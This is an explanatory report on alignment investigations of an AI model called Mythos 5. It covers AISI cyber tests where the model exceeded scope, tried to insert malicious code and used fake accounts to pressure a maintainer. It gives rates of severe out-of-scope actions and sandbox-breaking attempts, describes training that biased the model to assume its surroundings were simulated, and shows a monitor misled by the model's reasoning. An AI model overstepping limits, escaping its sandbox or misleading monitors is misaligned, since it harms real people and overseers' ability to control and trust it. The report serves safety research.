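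The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated a separate incident in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, so the configuration error behind the other incidents cannot explain this one. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

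Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

This is strong evidence that false belief is not a complete explanation, because the model acted even where its own answer was correct. It is not quite conclusive, because a direct question may prompt a model to consider something that played no part in its decision. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

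### Replications and the effect of training

To measure how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than all their predecessors. The released versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady improvement. Progress was clearer in a second set of tests, where models could finish a task only by probing or breaking the limits of their isolated environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

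These rates do not transfer directly to real use, because another AI system ran the tests and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every out-of-scope test run with severe harm, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The tests therefore cannot show how often a model would wrongly judge a real situation to be fake. The models did differ in how readily they judged a situation to be fake, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to do harm even after making that judgement.

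Models may learn during training to assume that they are in a simulation. Anthropic points out that many training tasks really are simulations, so models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain. The assumption would then be correct during training but wrong outside it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were.

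A training experiment supports the view that pressure to finish the task also contributes to the bias. Some training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward a model only for accepting failure. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that was trained from the same partly trained model but received more tasks of this and similar kinds. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, the version with extra tasks averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1. The extra tasks may also have taught the model to read evidence more carefully, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of accepting failure. Anthropic found no single cause of the bias.

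An agent's stated beliefs can also mislead monitors that watch for such behaviour. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. When the transcript included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor accepted that the environment was simulated and flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.
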